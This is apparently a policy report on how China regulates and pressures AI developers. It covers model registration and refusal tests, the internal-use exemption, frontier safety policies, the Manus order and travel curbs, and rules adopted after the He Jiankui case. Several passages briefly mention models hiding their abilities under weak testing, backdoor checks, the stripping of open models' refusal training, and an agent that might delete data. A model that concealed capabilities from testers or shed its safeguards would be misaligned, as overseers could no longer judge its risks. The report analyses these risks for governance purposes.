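Another test measures refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Without the second set, a developer could pass by training the model to avoid talking about China at all, so that set has to cover the country's political system, history and heroes, among other subjects.

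A high score is weaker evidence than it seems, because part of it may come from practising on similar questions. The standard suggests that developers use a question bank to improve the model during training and then retest it. Testers must update the bank every month, which helps a little.

The company files the results through its local cyberspace office, and the national CAC completes the filing. An app that calls a model already on the list needs only a simpler registration with the local office. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and 955 apps the simpler registration, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Four months earlier the totals were 988 and 598, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Officials therefore completed about two full filings a day. At that pace they probably cannot examine most of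 the models very deeply, though they could spend more time on the few near the frontier.

### Labels, updates and penalties

The company's duties continue after launch. Since September 2025, a labelling standard, GB 45438-2025, has required visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content. The standard is mandatory, as the absence of a "T" in its number shows. The company must also employ enough people to monitor the service, suspend users who keep entering illegal requests, and tell the public which registered model it uses. Testers' lists of forbidden keywords must have at least 10,000 entries and be updated every week.

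If the model produces illegal content, the company must stop it, retrain the model and report the problem to the authorities. Officials can also inspect the service and make the company explain its training data and algorithms. For violations that other laws do not cover, Article 21 lets officials issue warnings, criticize the company publicly and order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service, which is probably the penalty a large developer would fear most.

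CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how often they update their models. For example, companies reassess their own models after an update, and only if the update is "important", which the standard doesn't define.

The CAC supplements this routine supervision with campaigns. Its 2026 campaign against AI abuses began in April, and the first targets included unregistered models, weak safety filters, missing labels and poisoned training data. In the first phase, officials acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, and removed nine open-source datasets, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The second phase focused on fake news, impersonation and harm to children. By early September, officials had acted against over 2,400 more websites and apps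 in that phase, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

The cases that officials publicised were mostly small. They included social media accounts that posted AI-made footage of disasters that never happened, and several sites whose AI characters produced pornographic conversations. Sites that refused to clean up faced penalties ranging from a warning or a fine to removal from app stores or closure.

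Neither notice lists a leading developer among the offenders. The notices list Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax as companies that improved their filters or data checks during the campaign. Perhaps they comply, since they are easy to find and have a huge market to lose. But the campaign provides no evidence of what would happen if the CAC told one of them to withdraw its best model.

App stores make the system easier to enforce. During the first phase, Huawei began checking registration and labels when reviewing apps for its store, which gives small developers a reason to register even if no official ever visits them. Regulators have no similar checkpoint for a model that its developer uses only internally.

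### Where the rules stop

Article 2 limits the Interim Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop and use generative AI but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". Reuters' *China publishes interim rules on generative AI* reported in July 2023 that regulators had narrowed the rules this way to support the technology's development. Beijing was signalling at the time that its long crackdown on technology companies was ending.

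A developer can therefore train a model of any size without filing anything under the Interim Measures. It can also use the model in-house indefinitely, for example to write code for the next one. Military systems are outside the rules too, since nobody offers them to the public.

This boundary was still in place in late 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China cited the 2023 measures as the basis for its registrations in November. In April, it and four other agencies issued new rules on AI companions and similar services that imitate a human personality. Those rules, in force since July, also apply only to services for the public in China, as City-Yuwa's Japanese translation shows.

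The rules do cover some aspects of training. A company that wants to launch its model has to keep records of where the data came from, how it checked the model for hidden backdoors, and how it separated the computers used for training from those that run the service. But it shows these records to the authorities after training is over. The standard also doesn't require the company to report how much compute it used, so the registry would do little to help enforce a compute limit. Beijing would need another legal basis to order a pause, though it could probably write one quickly.

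### Catastrophic risk in official documents

Chinese authorities have written a lot about AI catastrophes, but very little of it is binding. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, Xi told the Politburo that China should set up systems to monitor AI, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reviews the documents that followed.

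The AI Safety Governance Framework is the most detailed document on the risks themselves, but companies don't have to follow it. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote it with CNCERT, the government's computer emergency team. The first version came out in September 2024 and Framework 2.0 a year later. The dangers it lists include help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the loss of human control over AI. Framework 2.0 made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

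TC260 also issued emergency-response guidelines for generative AI in September 2025. They sort incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, into ten types and four levels of severity. They also set out how companies should prepare for, watch for, contain and learn from emergencies. If China and the United States ever agree on which AI incidents they must report to each other, China will already have a severity scale to start from.

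China revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to add language on monitoring and assessing AI risks and on security oversight. The law is binding, but the new language is general and does not require a developer to run any particular test.

None of the 31 risks in the registration standard is about weapons, hacking or loss of control. A February 2024 predecessor did tell developers to pay attention to long-term risks, and mentioned models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. The drafters may have left these out because they thought companies were not ready to test for them, or because they cared less about them. An answer that explained how to build a bomb would presumably still fail, as promotion of terrorism or as content that the law prohibits. But the standard does not require testers to check whether a model could guide someone through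 growing a dangerous virus.

Regulators sometimes act on what an AI system does rather than what it writes. In early 2026 an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. CNCERT warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators then restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, citing data security. Beijing responded quickly to an unfamiliar problem, but it can control what its own agencies install much more easily than it can judge a frontier model before release.

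### What Chinese developers test and publish

Most of the leading developers have promised to do more than the rules require. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed AI Safety Commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, partly by red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). In July 2025, five more companies signed an updated version, which called for stronger assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields".

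There is much less public evidence of the tests themselves. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. The survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results.

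Published frontier safety policies are rarer still. MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish theirs, but Zhang and colleagues report that none has. Eight of the twenty signatories failed to publish, including these three and some Western companies. By December 2025, twelve companies worldwide had published a policy.

China's most detailed document of this kind is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. The laboratory is a nonprofit institute, not one of the leading commercial developers. The framework sets two thresholds for each danger. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs extra precautions and oversight before work continues. Crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release. One red line is making it easier for people to obtain and spread harmful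 biological agents. The laboratory has also built and run a set of tests for frontier risks, so at least one Chinese institution knows how to do this testing.

### Using the registry to require safety policies

Zhang and colleagues propose that China make frontier safety policies a condition of registration. They would add to both parts of the existing review, the check of the company's documents and the test of the model.

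A frontier developer would have to file a safety policy along with its data records and monitoring plan. The policy would identify several dangerous abilities that the current model does not yet have, and commit the company to particular precautions if a later model acquires them. For instance, a company might promise to store a model's weights under much tighter security and limit who can use it once the model can find and exploit serious software flaws without help. The testers would run tests for catastrophic risks in addition to the existing question banks, and could start with the Shanghai laboratory's tests.

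One argument for the proposal is that it fits what Chinese leaders already say they want. Chinese emergency law starts with prevention and early warning, and a safety policy provides both. California, New York and the European Union have all added similar policies to their rules.

Voluntary policies also may not last. Anthropic published the first one in 2023, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to make such policies compulsory.

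Miles Kodama, one of the paper's co-authors, goes further, claiming that Chinese regulators already have the legal authority and operational capacity to do this. They already make companies filter enormous datasets and pass long tests for political content, which is more work than Western rules on catastrophic risk require. Writing a safety policy and running some tests on biological weapons would be a small burden by comparison.

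Kodama is probably right about the CAC's legal authority over public releases. Article 17 already requires a security assessment, and Article 16 tells ministries to write more specific rules for different kinds of AI, so the CAC could add new tests without waiting for a new law. But Article 2 would still exempt a model that its developer never offers to the public. Registration conditions could reach a little further, because the CAC could require a company seeking approval for a public chatbot to adopt a policy that also covers training and internal use. The CAC would then depend on the company to follow that policy where officials do not normally look.

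### Forbidden speech and dangerous skills

Operational capacity is harder to judge, because checking a model for forbidden speech is a different job from checking it for dangerous capabilities. To check for political content, testers ask questions and read the answers. Any trained official can tell whether an answer insults a revolutionary hero, and software can do most of the sorting. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers need biologists, and sometimes a trial comparing people with and without the model. They also have to work hard to draw out the model's full abilities, because a dangerous model can look harmless if it is tested carelessly.

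A 90% pass mark also makes little sense for such dangers. The CAC can tolerate an occasional bad answer about history, because it does limited harm and officials can have it corrected. Somebody looking for instructions for a weapon needs only one good answer. If a model gave way on one attempt in ten, and each attempt were independent, a person who tried ten times would succeed with a probability of

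1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Regulators could set a stricter pass mark, but developers mostly pass content tests by training a model to refuse, which leaves the underlying knowledge in place. If the developer publishes the weights, users can train the refusals away. A regulator would therefore have to measure what the model can do when it is not refusing, and the current standard includes no such test.

These differences weaken Kodama's argument but don't defeat it. The routine of filing, testing before launch, monitoring and retesting would work much the same whatever the tests measured. The CAC would also need the harder tests for only ten or so developers, not for the roughly one thousand services on its list. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute, already has some relevant experience. In November 2025 it reported on 15 code-writing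 models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get a model to produce complete code for an attack, which is quite close to what a dangerous-capability test measures.

The more serious difficulty is that most of the institutions with this expertise lack authority. The Academy can publish a worrying report, but neither it nor the Shanghai laboratory can stop a release. TC260 writes standards that other bodies enforce. Xue Lan, who chaired the Hong Kong panel in December, also chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, but its role is to advise the government. The CAC can keep a model off the market, but most of its experience is in controlling information.

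The CAC also relies on companies for technical knowledge. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax helped to draft the registration standard, alongside universities, CNCERT and a research institute of the police ministry. Regulators in many countries work this way, and it probably makes the rules more practical. The CAC knows what it wants on political content and can check models' answers itself. But if a developer claimed that its model would not help a bioweapons programme, the CAC would for now need others to assess that claim.

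Beijing could close this gap fairly easily. The CAC could have the Shanghai laboratory test every frontier model before release and could act on the results. Several ministries would have to agree on who tests the models and who sees the results, but an order from the top leadership would probably settle that. Building a team of testers large enough to keep up with new models might take a year or two. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, companies might still under-report because they would partly be auditing themselves.

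### The promised AI law

A national AI law could extend the rules to training and internal use, but China does not have one yet, as Caixin noted on 4 November 2026. The State Council's annual plans listed such a law as early as 2023. TMTPost reported that the NDRC, the planning agency, promised in July 2026 to speed up the law. The NDRC repeated the promise on 3 November.

The November statement was more specific. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said the government would set safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) ("China fits AI with a 'safety valve'"). Developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. To keep the burden on companies light, Wang also promised transition periods and regulatory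 sandboxes, where they can experiment under looser rules.

A model's life cycle includes its training, so standards of this kind could cover what the 2023 measures leave out. Whether they do depends on wording the government has not published. The final 2023 measures were narrower than their draft, and the NDRC, which wants AI to grow quickly, may well prefer to leave research alone again.

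## How the state can press private AI companies

The registration system covers only models that companies offer to the public. But officials have never needed an AI law to make a Chinese technology company change what it is doing. They can summon its founder, delay its stock-market listing, cut off its foreign funding, stop its engineers from leaving the country or arrest its executives. In 2026 they used several of these powers on AI companies, mainly to stop technology, money and people from leaving for the United States.

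### Summonses, Party branches and 1% stakes

The mildest form of pressure is the *yuetan*, an "invitation to talk". An agency calls in a company's executives, tells them what it wants changed and waits for them to change it. The agency does not have to show that the company broke a law, and because it makes no formal decision, the company has nothing to appeal. In April 2021 the market regulator and two other agencies summoned 34 internet companies together and gave them a month to correct their own violations.

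Officials also use such meetings to prepare new rules. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, a July 2026 Reuters story in The Straits Times, reported, citing unnamed sources, that Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai had attended talks with the authorities about limiting foreign access to their best models. The commerce ministry hosted the talks, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD.

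In October the ministry proposed export controls that would require companies to register before exporting certain AI technologies. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes a state-media account that both companies had registered within a week. If the account is right, two leading developers complied with the rule while it was still a draft, more than three weeks before public comment closed.

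Party branches give officials a permanent presence inside companies. Party rules call for a branch in any company with at least three Party members, and company law requires the company to accommodate it. The Party committee in a state-owned company discusses big decisions before the board does, but the Party organization in a private company usually has much less say. It is probably most useful to Beijing for passing down instructions and learning what the company is doing.

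The state also buys very small stakes with special rights, often called golden shares. In April 2021 an entity backed by a fund under the Cyberspace Administration took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, along with the right to name one of its three directors. A similar investor took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in early 2023. Beijing wanted these stakes mostly to monitor news and video. They may not give it a say in how a company trains models, though a director could raise the subject.

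### Foreign money and the Manus order

AI startups often spend more than they earn for years, and their investors usually need a stock-market listing to get their money out. Chinese regulators can block a listing in Shanghai. Since March 2023, companies have also had to file with the securities regulator before listing abroad, including in Hong Kong. A founder who hopes to list therefore has good reason to keep officials happy.

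Beijing can also review foreign investment on national security grounds, as it did with Manus in its most forceful AI case so far. Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as market research on their own. Its founders started the company in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 they turned it into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought it in late December for about $2 billion.

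On 8 January 2026 a commerce ministry spokesperson said the government would examine Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). In March the authorities barred two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. On 27 April China's planning agency, the NDRC, ordered the parties to undo the deal. Meta responded that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law", according to MLex's *China orders Meta to unwind Manus deal amid tech transfer concerns* (2026).

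The order was a single sentence and gave no reasons. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains why Beijing probably chose to use its investment rules. Export controls and data rules would have let officials investigate the change of ownership but not reverse it. Competition law would have let them reverse it, but only after a long review and a published explanation. The investment rules, in force since 2021, let the NDRC review a deal that nobody had reported and simply prohibit it. Beijing had never before used them to unwind a deal that had already closed.

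Meta complied, and by mid-June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). That same month, Manus's original investors were planning to buy the company back for $2 billion, according to *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026). Beijing could not have seized Manus's servers in Singapore, but two of Manus's founders could not leave China, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers.

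Beijing got Manus back without ruining the company, which has done well. On 8 October its parent company announced that it was independent again and had raised more than $500 million, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). By June its annualized revenue was reportedly about $500 million, five times the level when Meta bought it.

Three days before the Manus order, Bloomberg reported that the NDRC and other agencies had told several private technology companies to refuse American money unless the government approved it. Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) names Moonshot AI, and Reuters' summary of the same report adds StepFun, another AI startup. Reuters later corrected its account of ByteDance to say that regulators had "decided on" similar limits for the company but had not necessarily told it.

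The Manus order is public, but the report about American capital relies entirely on unnamed sources. It is plausible, and Chinese labs can probably cope with the restriction. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October from two Chinese companies, Tencent and the battery maker CATL. China Money Network's *Beijing’s Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China’s Innovation Landscape* (2026) puts state-linked investors' share of capital in China's private-equity market at over 90% in 2022, up from 79% in 2021. A startup that turns away American investors will often end up with shareholders who answer to the government.

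### Passports and arrests

In May 2026 Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval before travelling abroad (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that the controls began at DeepSeek and that companies asked top researchers to hand in their passports.

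By late September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel abroad, even for short trips. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令* (2026) ("Afraid they'll all run to America? Beijing widens exit limits on tech talent") summarises the Bloomberg report of this, which again relied on unnamed sources. The rule was not a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether it applied to the families of everyone under restriction.

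China's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), which took effect on 15 September, allows ministries to stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if the person has broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. Officials must normally give written reasons, but they can keep the ban secret from the person if national security might be at stake.

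This regulation does not authorise what Bloomberg described. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at Han Kun, point out that it applies only to people who have committed a violation, so officials cannot use it to stop someone from leaving the country because of their job or employer. They also distinguish a formal exit ban, which border guards enforce, from an organisation's internal rules on approval and safekeeping of documents. An engineer whose company holds their passport can't fly abroad, even though they may be under no legal ban.

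Detention is the harshest tool. In February 2023 Bao Fan, a banker who had helped arrange some of China's largest technology mergers, disappeared. His firm first said it could not reach him, and later that he was cooperating with an investigation. He did not return for more than two years. One such case is enough to deter most founders. Fast-growing companies tend to have broken some rule on tax, data or finance, so investigators who want a case against an executive can often find one.

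### Ten days for Ant, four for Didi

The state did not force an AI company to give up its main business in any of the 2026 cases. The best evidence on whether it could is the crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022.

Ant Group, the payments and lending company that Jack Ma founded, was due to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. It expected to raise over $34 billion, more than any company had ever raised in a listing. Regulators had worried for some time about its lending, because banks carried nearly all the risk on the loans Ant arranged. In a speech on 24 October, Ma accused Chinese banks of a pawnshop mentality and regulators of stifling innovation. Four agencies summoned Ma and Ant's top executives on 2 November, and the next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023.

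Didi, the ride-hailing company, listed in New York on 30 June 2021. The Cyberspace Administration had reportedly urged it to check the security of its data before listing, but Didi went ahead. Two days later the regulator opened a review, and two days after that it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. The company left the New York exchange the following June and paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) in July. It could not sign up new customers again until January 2023.

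The Didi case shows that informal guidance can fail and that Beijing can quickly compensate when it does. The company seems to have mistaken a warning for a suggestion, and many other companies presumably took such warnings more seriously afterwards. Officials still let existing customers use the app throughout, probably because millions of drivers depended on it.

### The tutoring ban

On 24 July 2021 the Party leadership and the State Council published an order that ended most of the private tutoring industry. Companies teaching school subjects to children in the nine years of compulsory education had to become non-profits and could no longer raise money on the stock market. The order also banned tutoring in these subjects at weekends and during school holidays. Families were spending roughly $100 billion a year on tutoring, and the leadership blamed it for exhausting children and discouraging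 parents from having more of them.

The legal tutoring industry collapsed within months. By February 2022, the education ministry counted 9,728 tutoring centres for school subjects, down 92% from about 124,000. The number of online providers fell from 263 to 34. New Oriental, one of the largest companies, dismissed 60,000 people in 2021, and its founder said its revenue had fallen by 80%. It survived partly by having former teachers sell farm produce in online broadcasts.

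Demand for tutoring continued because children still faced the same competitive entrance exams. Tutors began teaching in flats, cafés and families' homes. As early as September 2021 the ministry issued a notice against disguised tutoring, naming "live-in teachers", "high-end housekeeping" and private lessons that several families paid for together. Two years later parents in some big cities told reporters they were paying more than before the ban. Nobody has a good count of this market, but new rules with fines of up to 100,000 yuan took effect in October 2023, which suggests it had survived. By 2024 officials were quietly easing off.

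It is easy to see why tutors carried on. Suppose one charges 500 yuan an hour and teaches 20 hours a week, earning 10,000 yuan. If the chance of getting caught in a given year is 5% and the fine is the full 100,000 yuan, then

expected fine = 0.05 × 100,000 = 5,000 yuan a year

That is half a week's income. New Oriental could not take the same risk, because it had a famous name, leases on hundreds of classrooms and shares traded in New York.

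### Why regulation swings between lax and harsh

Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, offers an explanation for this pattern in *High Wire* (2024). China's leaders set a broad direction, and agencies try to work out what will please them. When the leaders want growth, an agency that goes after a successful company risks being blamed for hurting the economy. Companies lobby to keep things that way, and problems grow while the leaders hear little about them.

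Then something alarms the leaders, and they signal that they want action. No agency now wants to look soft, and each sees a chance to gain power over a rich industry. They all act at once, and no one adds up the damage. The leaders learn of the damage late. When they do, they change the signal, the agencies ease off, and the cycle can start again.

The crackdown fits this account well. Agencies that had tolerated Ant for years moved against it within days of Ma's speech, and others soon opened cases too. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value. In March 2022, as share prices plunged, the vice-premier Liu He promised to introduce policies that markets would welcome and to end the campaign early.

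Others think the crackdown was more deliberate. In December 2020 the leadership called for an end to the "disorderly expansion of capital", and it may have wanted most of what followed. The tutoring ban in particular looks like a considered decision, since Xi had publicly criticised the industry months earlier. Both views can be partly true, since leaders may choose the target while rivalry between agencies determines how severely those agencies treat it.

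In later work on AI, Angela Zhang argues that regulators have regulated the industry lightly because the state badly wants it to succeed, and that dangers could build up as a result. On this view, a serious AI accident would bring a sudden and excessive reaction. A US–China agreement would need steady pressure for years, which this system seems bad at.

### What the labs can do in return

AI companies can push back by lobbying, as they seem to have done with some success over the 2023 rules on generative AI. They also have some leverage because officials rely on their technical knowledge.

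AI companies can try to leave China, but this has become much harder. Manus had moved its headquarters, core staff and legal domicile, but Beijing still acted against it. O'Melveny notes that the NDRC's order referred to the Manus "project" rather than to any legal entity, apparently to disregard the company's new location. A State Council regulation on investment abroad took effect in July 2026, and Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe it as the first to set out systematic duties and legal liability for Chinese investors who move money out of the mainland. Young researchers can still leave before they become important enough to need permission. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) ("They fear a technology leak"), Bloomberg's report on families similarly concluded that ambitious specialists may have to choose early between a career in China and one abroad.

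Withholding information is probably a lab's best defence. Every tool described so far works on things officials already know about, such as a listing, an acquisition or an app. Officials have no reason to summon a company if they don't know that it has begun a large training run, or that its newest model can break into computer networks. Harsh punishment can lead companies to hide more, as it does with local officials.

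The labs also have bargaining power because Beijing needs them. Chinese leaders want to catch up with the United States in AI, and only a few companies can do it. The government would probably not ruin DeepSeek over a missed safety test.

Success has done little to protect companies in the past, however. Ant and Alibaba were the pride of Chinese technology in 2020, and state media had celebrated Manus as the next DeepSeek. Beijing can also punish the people who run a company while leaving its engineers at work, as it largely did with Ma. Each lab is also easier to replace than the whole industry. If the authorities kept Moonshot's models off the market for six months, its customers could move to DeepSeek or Alibaba, with little effect on China's overall progress in AI.

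A pause would remove that safety valve, because it would stop all the labs at once. The leadership would have to accept slower progress across the whole industry, and the companies would share an interest in persuading it not to go ahead. The 2026 cases are weak evidence of whether the leadership would resist that pressure, since all of them served the goal of keeping Chinese AI strong and in China. The tutoring case is better evidence of what happens when leaders decide that an industry is doing harm, but they never saw tutoring companies as essential to competing with America.

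### A few large companies and many small ones

Pressure works best when officials want a few large companies to stop doing something visible. If Xi Jinping decided that no lab should start a new frontier training run, ministries could summon the heads of every major developer within a week. Most of them have a stock listing to protect and remember what happened to Jack Ma, and they may have had to hand over their passports. They would very probably agree, and at first most would comply.

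The same tools are less effective at getting companies to do something well. A summons can get ten labs to test their models for dangerous capabilities within weeks, but it can't ensure that the tests are good.

Pressure on thousands of small operators mostly removes those that advertise. A pause on frontier training would not face this problem for now, because small operators cannot train frontier models. Limits on what people do with models that are already public would face it immediately, because a small team that removes an open model's safeguards, like a maths tutor, has little to fear from a summons.

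## Controlling research inside laboratories: the response to the gene-edited babies

Officials can pressure a laboratory only over work they know about, and research can go on for years before it produces visible results. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had altered the genes of twin girls before birth. He had apparently done this without any Chinese regulator knowing. Beijing has since written much stricter rules for research on human genes. It has also extended ethics committee review, one of its main tools, to some AI research.

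### How He Jiankui got past the checks

He Jiankui was an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. He used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, on embryos from couples in which the man had HIV. He wanted to make the children resistant to HIV by disabling CCR5, a gene that the virus relies on to infect cells.

The National Health Commission's *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019) summarises what investigators from Guangdong province found. He Jiankui put together his own team from June 2016 and paid for the experiment himself. He recruited eight couples using forged ethics documents. China did not allow people with HIV to have fertility treatment, so he replaced the volunteers' blood-test results with those of healthy people. According to the South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’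 jailed for three years in modified baby case*, the doctors who implanted the embryos did not know about the editing. Each of these checks relied on information he supplied, so he could pass them by falsifying it.

A journalist exposed the experiment. He Jiankui wanted to publish in Nature, which requires researchers to register clinical trials publicly before submitting a paper, as MIT Technology Review later explained. On 8 November 2018, about 20 months after the trial began, he posted it on China's clinical trial registry. The registry told him the same day that the application did not meet its requirements, according to Caixin's *Researcher Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment* (2018). But the journalist, Antonio Regalado, found the documents online and broke the story on 25 November in MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018). GEN's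 *CRISPR's China Crisis* adds that He Jiankui had already given exclusive interviews to the Associated Press, so a foreign news agency probably knew about the babies before the health ministry did.

The university dismissed him in January 2019. That December a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000), China Daily reported. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. By then a second woman had given birth to a third gene-edited baby.

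The charge was illegal medical practice, because none of the three defendants was a qualified doctor. China had no penalty for making gene-edited babies at the time, as Scientific American noted. A 2003 guidance to fertility clinics prohibited it, but Regalado reported that this might not have the force of law. China prosecuted He Jiankui despite this gap, after the case had drawn worldwide attention.

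### Seven years of new rules

In *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident*, the Chinese bioethicists Zhai, Lei and Qiu (2019) hoped the scandal would lead to a regulatory system that would stop outliers like He, and to careful scrutiny of other fields such as stem cells and synthetic biology. The government has since issued rules on most of this.

| Rule and start date | Conduct it covers | Who checks | Main penalty |
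|---|---|---|---|
| Human genetic resources regulation, July 2019 | Collecting, storing, using or exporting Chinese genetic samples and data | Science ministry at first, now the health ministry | For unapproved collection, fines of up to 5 million yuan or 10 times the illegal gains |
| Civil Code, Article 1009, January 2021 | Medical and scientific work on human genes and embryos | Courts, if somebody sues | None of its own |
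| Criminal Law amendment, March 2021 | Implanting gene-edited or cloned human embryos | Police and prosecutors | Up to seven years in prison |
| Biosecurity Law, April 2021 | Biotechnology research generally, sorted by risk | Health, science and farming departments | For prohibited research, fines of up to 10 million yuan or 20 times the illegal gains, and bans of up to life |
| Two sets of ethics-review measures, 2023 | Research on people, animals and embryos, and some AI research | The institution's own committee, plus outside experts for listed projects | Only those in other laws |
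| Genome-editing guidelines, July 2024 | Research that edits human genomes | Ethics committees | None |
| New biomedical technologies regulation, May 2026 | Trials of new gene and cell techniques on people | The hospital's committees, then the health ministry | For prohibited research, the same as under the Biosecurity Law |

The genetic resources regulation would have done little to stop He Jiankui, since much of it concerns foreign access to Chinese samples and data. The Criminal Law amendment fits his conduct almost exactly because it punishes implanting an edited embryo, which is fairly easy to prove if a child is born. It leaves embryo editing in a dish to the ethics committees. The 2024 guidelines contain the clearest ban on using heritable editing to start a pregnancy, but a researcher who ignored them would face punishment only under some other law.

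The first of the two 2023 measures covers life science and medicine. According to The Hastings Center, it extended ethics review to research on embryos, human tissue and health data, and to all research institutes, including those that work with business. The second, the Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), covers science in general. Any organisation doing sensitive research in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee of at least seven people, including some from outside the organisation. The organisation provides the committee's staff, offices and money. Five members are enough for a meeting, and two-thirds of those present can approve a project, so four votes may be enough.

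Seven kinds of project, including basic research that alters the genes of human embryos, need a second review by at least five experts. A ministry or provincial department appoints these experts, who cannot be members of the original committee. But the organisation running the project has its own committee decide whether the project is one of the seven kinds, and the organisation also has first responsibility for investigating its own violations.

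The newest rule is the State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research* (2025), which covers new biomedical technologies. Only hospitals in the top official grade may now run trials of these technologies, and they may not charge patients for taking part. Health officials can enter a site, copy its records and seize equipment, and they pay rewards to whistleblowers whose reports prove true.

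The hospital's academic and ethics committees still approve the trial. The hospital then has five working days to file it with the health ministry. The ministry has outside specialists evaluate the trial and must stop it if they find major risks. The regulation doesn't explicitly require the hospital to wait for that evaluation before treating anyone.

A stricter draft, which the ministry published in February 2019, would have required official approval before such trials began. China found it easier to punish an act that almost everyone condemned than to slow an industry it wanted to build. It changed the Criminal Law a little over two years after the scandal, but the rules for supervising hospitals took more than seven years to come into force and became weaker in the process.

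### A death at Xinhua Hospital

In July 2023 the parents of a girl with a rare developmental disorder asked a neuroscientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University to design a gene-editing treatment for her. They paid for the work themselves. On 24 March 2025, staff at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai injected her with viruses carrying the gene editor. She died a week later, aged six, from a complication of the treatment.

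The trial did not need approval from national regulators. According to The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026), doctors at major Chinese hospitals can test some new therapies after a local review, and this route has helped the country's biotech industry grow very fast. The ethics committee saw that the safety evidence was insufficient and asked for more. Shanghai's official inquiry found that the committee approved the trial on 2 January 2025 without receiving the evidence it had requested. A vice-president of the hospital chaired the committee.

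A safety test on monkeys, finished that February, showed warning signs, but the researchers did not promptly tell the head of the hospital trial about them. Four of the researchers accepted money or gifts from the family, including 900,000 yuan (about $125,000) for one researcher at the hospital.

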